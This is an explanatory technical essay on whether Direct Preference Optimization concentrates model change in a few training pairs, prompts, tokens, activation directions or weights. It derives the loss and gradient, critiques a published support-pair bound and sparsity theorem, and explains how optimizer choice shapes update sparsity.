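# Does preference optimization concentrate behavioural change on a few prompts, tokens or directions?

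## What preference optimization trains, and what "sparse" can mean

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, marks the better response in each pair, and trains the model to favour the marked responses. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and many other models used it. Reinforcement learning has since grown in importance, but DPO is still widely used because it takes little compute and is easy to run.

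Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, start from reports that preference optimization barely changes most of a model's weights, and they look for the reason in the DPO loss itself. The change might also be concentrated in a few training examples, a few prompts, a few words of each response or a few directions in the model's internal states. It can be sparse in one of these senses and widespread in another.

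### From next-token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

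Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities those weights produce. If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

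Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference optimization. The developer supplies prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and trains the model to increase $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for each pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate the given responses, but provides no information about which alternatives are worse.

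That comparison comes from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person chooses between them. In most of today's popular datasets, according to Lambert, a strong model does the rating.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turn comparisons into a training objective using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called the reward, and the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

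The trained model should earn a high reward without straying far from where it started. The usual gauge of "far" is the KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability where $Q$ puts little. The objective is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departing from it.

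This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains, with the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, is the margin:

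$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. DPO minimizes the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of the logistic loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

There is no separate reward model, and the model generates no text during training.

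### The gradient, and the weight that fades

The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest; training steps the opposite way. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it in a few lines. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen and drops out of the derivative of $m$ with respect to the weights. For one pair, the chain rule then gives

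$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of the update, towards the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the pair's weight in the update. At the start the trained model and the reference model are the same, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with margin 2 has weight 0.12, and at margin 5 the weight is below 0.01. A pair that the model gets wrong, with margin −2, has weight 0.88. Training therefore shifts weight from pairs the model has learned to pairs it has not. SFT has no such factor for a whole example. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could degenerate.

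Since the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of $y^+$ by 2 and that of $y^-$ by 10, the margin is $0.1\times(-2+10)=0.8$ and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although both responses have become less likely. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, so we cannot tell from the list of training pairs where behaviour will change.

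### Two neighbouring methods: RLVR and LoRA

Researchers often study DPO alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. In Lambert's example, the model must sum all primes below 20, and the program extracts its final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. RLVR therefore trains on text that the current model is already fairly likely to produce, known as in-distribution data. DPO does so only if its preference pairs come from that model or one close to it.

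The stages also run in sequence. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. Isolating the effect of DPO in such a model requires the checkpoints from just before and just after the DPO stage.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, can carry out any of these stages while training far fewer parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d\times k$, and train only an added term $BA$, where $B$ has size $d\times r$ and $A$ has size $r\times k$. The new matrix is $W_0+BA$, and $r$ caps the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in it. In GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288.

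### Five places where change could concentrate

Each place needs its own measure, and the ones below are simple enough to compare across models.

| Place | What one records | Measure of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | The weight $\sigma(-m)$ of each pair, added up over the whole run | Share of the total held by the top tenth of pairs |
| Prompts in use | KL divergence between trained and reference model on each of many new prompts | Share held by the top tenth of prompts |
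| Token positions | KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, given the same preceding text | Share held by the top tenth of positions |
| Activation directions | The shift in the model's internal state, at one layer, for each of many inputs | Share of the total squared shift that lies along the strongest direction |
| Weights | The update: weights after training minus weights before | Update sparsity: the share of weights that are unchanged, under a stated test of equality |

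Sasaki and Sato directly report the top-tenth share for training pairs, which would be 10 per cent if the weight were spread evenly. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the share was about 11 per cent after one pass through the data. After three passes, it was 44 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 52 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is a marked concentration, but the other nine tenths of the pairs still hold around half of the total weight. The measure also leaves out the size of each pair's gradient, so a pair with a high accumulated weight may have changed the model little.

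KL divergence can be broken down by prompt or by token position. The divergence on a prompt equals the sum of the next-token divergences along a response, averaged over responses drawn from the trained model. A model could change on every prompt but only in the opening words of its responses, a pattern called shallow alignment, or it could change on only a few prompts but throughout each response.

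Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers can find the strongest direction of change by running the same text through the model before and after training, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and applying a singular value decomposition. This standard procedure finds the direction with the largest share of the squared differences, then the next largest, and so on. Applied to a weight update, it gives the update's rank and its effective rank, which is the number of directions that account for most of the update's size.

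Counting unchanged weights is the most fragile of the five measures, though it looks the simplest. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that an exact count treats a tiny value the same as a large one, and that any noise makes the count useless. The usual fix is to count everything below a threshold as zero, but the result then depends on the threshold. They tested fifteen measures against six criteria, including that moving size from a large entry to a small one must lower the sparsity and that adding zero entries must raise it. Only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six. The top-tenth share is easier to read but cruder, since it does not change when size moves around within the top tenth.

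### Why one kind of concentration does not imply another

Consider two possible updates to a weight matrix with three rows and three columns:

$$\Delta W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2\\2&-2&4\\3&-3&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad\Delta W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of $\Delta W_1$ is a multiple of $(1,-1,2)$, so the update has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix, yet it changes all nine weights. The diagonal update $\Delta W_2$ changes only three weights but has full rank. This contrast is greater in larger matrices. A diagonal update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes only 4,096 of about 16.8 million weights, leaving 99.98 per cent unchanged, and still has full rank.

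LoRA with $r=1$ produces rank-one updates of the form $\Delta W_1$. For a square matrix of side 12,288, it trains 24,576 numbers and can change all 151 million entries. Training few parameters therefore doesn't imply changing few weights, and a successful LoRA run is evidence only about the rank of the update.

What happens to activations depends on the inputs as well. When a layer receives an input $(a,b,c)$, the update $\Delta W_1$ adds $(a-b+2c)$ times the vector $(1,2,3)$ to its output. The input $(1,0,0)$ shifts the output by $(1,2,3)$ and the input $(0,0,1)$ shifts it by $(2,4,6)$, along the same line. If thousands of prompts produce inputs for which $a-b+2c$ differs from zero, this single direction affects all of them. For the input $(1,1,0)$ the sum is zero and nothing moves, so if nearly all prompts gave inputs of that sort, the very same matrix would affect almost none. Nothing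 in the update alone tells the two cases apart. (Later layers can also bend a shift along one line into many directions, so a measurement at one layer holds for that layer only.)

The number of training pairs that drive a change also doesn't determine how many weights change. Each token position in a response contributes a column times a row to a weight matrix's gradient. This contribution has the same form as $\Delta W_1$, and in general none of its entries is zero. One pair could therefore dominate a run and change every weight in the matrix, while a thousand pairs could all change only the same three diagonal entries.

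### What a sparsity-inducing prior would do

The suggestion that DPO acts like a sparsity-inducing prior uses a term that has a fairly strict meaning in statistics. A prior is a probability distribution over a parameter's possible values before any data are observed. Finding the most probable value after observing the data is equivalent to fitting the data with an added penalty, and the prior determines the penalty's shape.

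Suppose the data alone would move three weights by 3, 0.4 and −0.2, and the error is half the squared distance from these values. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior corresponds to a penalty on the square of each change. With a penalty of 0.25 times the square, the best changes are 2, 0.27 and −0.13, so all three shrink by a third but none becomes zero. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, corresponds to a penalty on the absolute size of each change. With a penalty of 0.5 times that size, the best change is 2.5 for the first weight and exactly zero for the other two.

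Even the Laplace prior is only partly sparse. According to *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), values drawn at random from a Laplace distribution are practically never zero; zeros appear only in the single most probable estimate. A prior that itself favours exact zeros must put a lump of probability at zero and spread the rest over other values. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, and *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) adopts one for this reason. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) describes intermediate priors that let every coefficient be nonzero while most are small and only some are large, a pattern that is sparse only in a loose sense.

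Training a language model yields one set of weights rather than a distribution over them, so the most probable estimate is the closer analogy. The strict claim about DPO would then be that it sets to exactly zero the small changes that another method would have made with comparable data. Nothing in the loss does this explicitly. It contains no penalty on the weights, and $\beta$ restrains the model's output probabilities, not its weights. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as a pair is learned but stays positive at every finite margin, so no pair drops out completely. A weight may also show exactly zero change because a coarse number format such as bfloat16 rounded a small change away.

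A weaker claim, that DPO makes change more uneven than SFT does, could be true in any of the five places and false in the others. Even if either claim held for the weights, we couldn't conclude that the new behaviour is narrow or easy to undo, because $\Delta W_2$ leaves most weights unchanged but shifts the output for every input except zero.

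## What the mathematics of the objective implies

If DPO concentrates change, the cause could be either the model that is optimal under its objective or the path that gradient descent takes on a finite set of preference pairs. The optimal model has an exact formula, and nothing in that formula sets small changes to zero. The path is harder to analyse, and Sasaki and Sato's theorem is the main attempt to find sparsity in it.

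### The ideal solution has no threshold

Under the KL-penalized objective, the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 50 per cent, and $\beta=0.1$. If the first response's reward is higher by 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1}=2.72$ and its probability rises to 73 per cent. If the reward difference is only 0.01, the factor is $e^{0.1}=1.105$ and the probability rises to 52.5 per cent. If the rewards are equal, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

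The log-odds change by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so a small gap produces a small but nonzero change. An L1 penalty, which penalises absolute size and corresponds to a Laplace prior, can reduce small changes to exactly zero. With a strength of 0.5 on the change in log-odds, it would cut a change of 1 to 0.5, which moves a probability of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, and a change of 0.1 to zero.

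Under the best model, a prompt's response probabilities are exactly unchanged only if all its responses have the same reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the best model, so these probabilities stay the same however high the shared reward is. The number of such prompts depends on the reward, not on DPO.

Smooth change can still look concentrated. In the example, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.111 for the reward gap of 0.1 and 0.00125 for the gap of 0.01. A tenfold larger gap produces almost ninety times the divergence because, for small gaps, the divergence grows with the square of the gap. If one prompt in ten has the large gap and the other nine have the small one, the top tenth of prompts accounts for 91 per cent of the total divergence, even though every prompt has changed and no threshold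 is involved. Measured by change in log-odds, the same tenth accounts for 53 per cent. A high top-tenth share for prompts is therefore weak evidence of a sparsity-inducing mechanism.

The ideal solution has limited relevance to real training because it assumes a known reward and a model that can adopt any distribution. A real dataset has a finite number of pairs, usually with one label each. The loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, without reaching a minimum. If the model can satisfy every pair, longer training therefore pushes all the margins up without limit, and $\beta$ no longer fixes an end point. The direction in which the weights move can still be analysed.

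### From preference pairs to a maximum-margin problem

Sasaki and Sato answer this for a simplified model. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights alters each margin by roughly the inner product of $\Delta\theta$ with that margin's gradient. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Every margin starts at zero, so for pair $i$

$$m_i\approx\langle\Phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle,\qquad \Phi_i=\nabla_\theta m_i\big|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

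The feature $\Phi_i$ has one entry per weight and points in the direction that raises the pair's margin fastest. It is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus the gradient of the dispreferred response's, all multiplied by $\beta$. The approximation holds these gradients fixed throughout training at their values for the initial weights $\theta_0$. According to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the matrix of inner products between gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel, stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In real networks it is only approximately constant.

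When the margins are linear in $\Delta\theta$, the loss for pair $i$ is $\log(1+e^{-\langle\Phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle})$. This is logistic regression with input $\Phi_i$ and the same label for every pair. Sasaki and Sato then assume separability, meaning that a single change to the weights can make every margin positive.

Separability is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) cites Cover's theorem that, under mild conditions, a separating direction very probably exists once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. A language model has billions of weights and is trained on at most a few million preference pairs. But contradictory labels break separability. If two annotators judge the same pair in opposite ways, the features are $\Phi$ and $-\Phi$, and no change to the weights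 can raise both margins.

Gradient descent with very small steps now moves the weights to

$$\Delta\theta(T)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i(T)\,\Phi_i,\qquad A_i(T)=\int_0^T\sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

so the update is a sum of the features, each multiplied by the weight that its pair has accumulated over the run.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general theorem that gives the long-run behaviour of such a sum. Many directions classify separable data perfectly, and a training method's implicit bias is its tendency to end at a particular one. For gradient descent on the logistic loss, the length of $\Delta\theta$ grows without bound while its direction converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction $u^*$, which is the unit vector $u$ that maximises the smallest $\langle u,\Phi_i\rangle$.

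This happens because the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Suppose the current direction gives one pair twice the margin of another. When the margins are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.12, so both pairs influence the direction. When the margins reach 5 and 10, the weights are 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the pair with the smaller margin has almost 150 times the weight of the other. In the limit, only the pairs with the smallest margin, called the support pairs, influence the direction, and $u^*$ is a weighted sum of their features alone.

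Sasaki and Sato overstate the contrast with SFT, which they say lacks the logistic structure and so draws on all its examples. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to multiclass problems, and SFT is one, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. The SFT loss also has a fading factor, one minus the probability of the correct token, which acts on single tokens instead of whole pairs. If the SFT data are separable in the same linearized sense, SFT has a maximum-margin limit too.

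Training also approaches the limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. After any finite number of steps, every pair's feature is still in the sum.

The linear approximation is accurate only while the weights stay near their starting point, so long training makes it less reliable. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between the first epoch and the last, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the dispreferred ones from −258.9 to −436.9. A fall of 61 makes a response $e^{61}$ times less likely. Gradients taken at the start probably no longer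 describe the model by then, and Sasaki and Sato say that the linearization may not hold throughout the training of large models.

### How many support pairs are there?

The theorem requires the support pairs to be a small part of the dataset. The direct evidence for this is the accumulated weights $A_i$, measured on samples of 1,000 pairs. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, trained on human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the top tenth of pairs held about 11 per cent of the weight after one epoch. After 100 epochs they held 29 per cent in Small and 32 per cent in Medium, and after 1,000 epochs 40 and 44 per cent. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset, the share rose to 52.48 per cent over three epochs. Most of that rise came in the second epoch, when the share went from 11.75 to 41.82 per cent.

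The weight becomes uneven, as the theory predicts, but it is still spread almost evenly after one pass through the data, which is where many DPO runs stop.

The Llama figures are also odd for a running total. A pair can add at most 1 each time the model trains on it. The top tenth's share could therefore jump from 11.75 to 41.82 per cent in the second epoch only if the average weight in the first was below 0.2, although every pair begins at 0.5. Either nearly all the margins rose quickly and together in the first epoch, which would mean the model learned much the same thing from the different pairs, or the reported shares are not the running totals that the definition describes. Sasaki and Sato do not state $\beta$ or the optimizer, so it is hard to tell which.

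They also prove that the number of support pairs is at most $\lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma_*^2$. Here $K$ is the table of inner products between all the features, $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is its largest eigenvalue (roughly, how much of the features' total size lies along one shared direction), and $\gamma_*$ is the smallest value of $\langle u^*,\Phi_i\rangle$. From the runs with 100 pairs, they calculate bounds of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 pairs, respectively, are support pairs.

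The inequality is correct, but it can never show that support pairs are few. By the definition of $\gamma_*$, all $n$ pairs satisfy $\langle u^*,\Phi_i\rangle\ge\gamma_*$, whether or not they are support pairs. The squares of these $n$ numbers therefore add up to at least $n\gamma_*^2$. The same sum cannot exceed $\lambda_{\max}(K)$, since $u^*$ has length one. Putting the two together,

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\gamma_*^2}\ \ge\ n$$

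so the bound is never smaller than the number of pairs. A tiny case confirms it. For two pairs with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the largest eigenvalue is 1, the best direction is $(0.71,0.71)$ and $\gamma_*^2$ is 0.5, which gives a bound of 2. Sasaki and Sato replace $\gamma_*$ with the margin actually reached at the end of training, but the argument applies to that quantity as well. With 100 pairs, values of 14.58 and 11.33 cannot follow from the definitions as stated.

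General theory gives no reason to expect few support pairs either. Support pairs are the counterpart of support vectors in classical machine learning. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) studies when every training example becomes a support vector. For standard Gaussian features, this happens once the number of dimensions exceeds about $2n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 14,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 124 million weights in GPT-2 Small.

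When the pairs' feature vectors are all orthogonal, learning one pair doesn't change the margin on any other, so every pair needs a nonzero weight. For example, two such pairs with feature vectors of length 1 and 2 need weights of 1 and 0.25 to reach a margin of 1.

Real gradients are far from independent, so the relevant number of dimensions is the number they effectively fill. Hsu and colleagues quote a calculation by Buhot and Gordon for separable data with many more examples than dimensions. If examples outnumber dimensions ten to one, slightly under a tenth of the examples are support vectors. Having few support pairs would therefore suggest that the preference pairs overlap heavily and fill few dimensions. That may well be true of human preferences about chatbot answers, but it would be a property of the data, which the logistic loss does not guarantee.

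### Cancellation between the two responses

For their theorem, Sasaki and Sato also assume that each feature vector $\Phi_i$ has few nonzero entries. They argue that the two responses in a pair often share tokens, especially at the beginning, and that the gradients for shared tokens cancel when one response's gradient is subtracted from the other's.

The gradient contributions from the two responses cancel exactly only until the responses first differ. Before that token, the model predicts the same token from the same text at each position, so the two contributions are identical. After it, even a token that appears in both responses follows different text, so its two gradients generally differ.

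Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, examined how much overlap remains. They trained GPT-2 Small to name the sentiment of a tweet, using pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions for the words "positive" and "negative", but their cosine similarity was much higher for the identical words, in some cases close to 1 (the same direction).

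Two gradients with a cosine close to 1 still don't fully cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If they are equally long, their difference is 14 per cent as long as either of them at a cosine of 0.99, and 45 per cent at 0.9. This difference affected training. The preferred response became more likely only when the answer was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". When both responses continued with identical words after the one that differed, the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the ending was longer.

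A single position that fails to cancel can also affect nearly every weight, because its contribution to a weight matrix's gradient generally has no zero entries. Shared tokens can make the entries of $\Phi_i$ smaller, but after the responses diverge they seldom make those entries zero. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse if numerical precision were unlimited.

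Sasaki and Sato count the near-zero entries in one representative feature vector per model, using pairs from UltraFeedback. They compare this vector with the SFT gradient, which uses only the preferred response.

| Model | Near zero under DPO (%) | Near zero under SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91.29 | 3.86 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 94.82 | 4.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.51 | 16.44 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.93 | 19.72 |
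| Gemma-2-9B-it | 92.12 | 13.57 |

The gap is large and consistent across models, but it does not measure cancellation alone, because the DPO feature contains the factor $\beta$ and the SFT gradient does not. If $\beta$ was 0.1, a common choice, every entry of the DPO vector was ten times smaller before any cancellation, which alone would put more entries below a fixed threshold. Sasaki and Sato give neither $\beta$ nor the threshold. Dividing both vectors by their length before counting would show how much of the gap remains once differences in scale are removed. They acknowledge that responses with nothing in common would produce no cancellation, and that they assume rather than derive the sparsity of the features.

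### The dual-sparsity theorem in numbers

The two halves combine into what Sasaki and Sato call dual sparsity, meaning that the limiting direction $u^*$ is a sum of a few features, each with few nonzero entries. If there are $|SV|$ support pairs and no feature has more than $s$ nonzero entries, then $u^*$ has at most $|SV|\cdot s$ nonzero entries. This bound follows by simple counting, but how useful it is depends on how small the product is.

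If we take the published figures at face value and treat near-zero entries as zeros, the theorem allows up to $14\times8.71=122$ per cent of GPT-2 Small's weights to change, because the model has at most 14 support pairs and 8.71 per cent of entries are not near zero. A limit above 100 per cent excludes nothing. For GPT-2 Medium, the limit is $11\times5.18=57$ per cent. Both calculations combine figures from different settings, since the support-pair counts are for 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and the near-zero shares are for UltraFeedback. The corrected bound requires 100 in place of 14 and 11, which makes both products several times the size of the model.

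The sum would still be sparse if the features overlapped, with the same few weights active in every pair. The theorem does not imply this overlap, which would be an additional fact about language models.

Near-zero entries can still add up to a large sum. A hundred entries just below the threshold, all with the same sign, add up to almost a hundred times the threshold. In real training every pair contributes, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the bottom 90 per cent of pairs still held 47.5 per cent of the weight after three epochs. The theorem does not cover the signs of small entries, so it does not establish whether they cancel or accumulate across pairs.

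The theorem includes two mechanisms that make change uneven, fading pair weights and partial cancellation. Neither reduces a change to exactly zero, so the theorem does not explain why researchers find so many unchanged parameters in trained models.

### The optimizer determines which norm stays small

Sasaki and Sato's argument concerns plain gradient descent and uses the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, to define the maximum-margin direction. That norm corresponds to the Gaussian prior, so it does not favour exact zeros. Other training methods keep other norms small, even when applied to the same loss.

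In a model with two weights and one preference pair whose feature is $(3,1)$, a weight change $(w_1,w_2)$ produces a margin of $3w_1+w_2$. Infinitely many changes achieve a required margin of 1. Which one is smallest depends on whether we measure size by the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute value).

| Norm | Smallest change with margin 1 | Method that tends towards it |
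|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.3, 0.1) | Gradient descent |
| L1 | (1/3, 0) | Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time |
| L-infinity | (1/4, 1/4) | Adam, under conditions given below |

Only the L1 solution leaves any weights unchanged. Soudry and colleagues report that coordinate descent with small steps produces this solution, but nobody uses that method to train language models.

The usual optimizer is Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of that entry's size. Gradient descent on the pair above moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, whereas Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that this difference persists on separable data with a logistic loss, where Adam tends to the maximum L-infinity margin. This solution is the opposite of sparse,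 because it spreads the change across the weights as evenly as possible.

Their proof leaves out a small number $\epsilon$ that software adds to Adam's divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With $\epsilon$ included, Adam behaves like gradient descent once the gradients have shrunk far below $\epsilon$, and it eventually converges to the L2 solution. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) derives how long each phase lasts when the step size falls as one over the square root of the step number. The updates start to resemble gradient descent after a time that grows as $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, when the solution still nearly maximizes the L-infinity margin. Getting close to the L2 solution takes a time that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. With the default $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$ is about 340, while $1/\epsilon$ is 100 million. These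 are not step counts, because the theory does not give the constants or the exact power, but they suggest that a run of ordinary length never reaches the L2 solution.

Both proofs assume that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies the other extreme, one example per step, and constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the L2 solution instead. DPO training uses batch sizes between these extremes, so its exact bias is unknown, but none of the three results suggests a bias toward the L1 solution.

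Adam also weakens the argument from cancellation. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and a steady gradient $g$, the step is proportional to $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$. A gradient entry of $10^{-3}$ gives 1.00 and one of $10^{-7}$ gives 0.91, so a weight whose gradient is ten thousand times smaller moves almost as far. Weights whose entries in $\Phi_i$ count as near zero can therefore receive nearly full-sized updates.

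Experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues are consistent with this, though they used RLVR rather than DPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than $10^{-5}$. AdamW left 91.30 per cent of the weights unchanged, and plain minibatch gradient descent left 99.99 per cent. Average scores on the test problems were about the same. Adding momentum to gradient descent hardly altered the count. RMSProp, which rescales each entry of the update as AdamW does but has no momentum, left 86.47 per cent unchanged. The rescaling therefore seems to explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that it enlarges tiny updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

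The DPO loss alone therefore cannot fully explain sparse updates. The loss determines which preference pairs still affect the weights, but the optimizer determines how the update is distributed across the weights, and the usual optimizer spreads it widely.

### From a few pairs to many prompts

Suppose that only a few pairs did determine the update. Would behaviour then change on only a few prompts? The linear model gives a direct answer. Take any new prompt $x$ with two candidate responses $a$ and $b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ minus that of $\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)$. The change in the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ is approximately $\langle g,\Delta\theta\rangle$. Since $\Delta\theta$ is a weighted sum of the training features,

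$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,\langle g,\Phi_i\rangle$$

Each training pair contributes to the change in behaviour on a new prompt in proportion to its accumulated weight times its gradient similarity to that prompt. Sasaki and Sato use similar gradient inner products to estimate how much training on one preference dataset disturbs another.

The number of prompts that change depends on their similarities to the weighted training pairs, not on how many pairs share the weight. Suppose three pairs have weights of 4, 3 and 3, all the others have weight zero, and each of 1,000 new prompts has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the three. The log-odds change by $(4+3+3)\times0.1=1$ on every prompt, so a response with a probability of 50 per cent goes to 73 per cent on all 1,000. If 950 of the prompts had similarity zero, only 50 would change. Both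 results stay the same if the total weight is spread over a hundred pairs, with a weight of 0.1 each and the same similarities.

In the maximum-margin limit, having few support pairs implies broad change on the training prompts. Take three pairs with features $(1,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. The smallest change by the L2 norm that gives each pair a margin of at least 1 is $(1,0)$, which is the first pair's feature. That pair ends with a margin of 1 and the other two with margins of 3. In general, support pairs are by definition the ones with the smallest margin, so if 14 of 100 pairs were support pairs, the model's preferences would have shifted at least as much on the other 86 as on those 14.

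The formula was in use before it was applied to DPO. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a one-step version due to Ren and Sutherland to study why models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. This version multiplies three terms: the current probabilities on the new prompt, the gradient similarity between that prompt and the training prompt, and the push from the loss on the training example. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it from SFT to DPO and finds that lowering the probability of the dispreferred response can also lower that of the preferred one.

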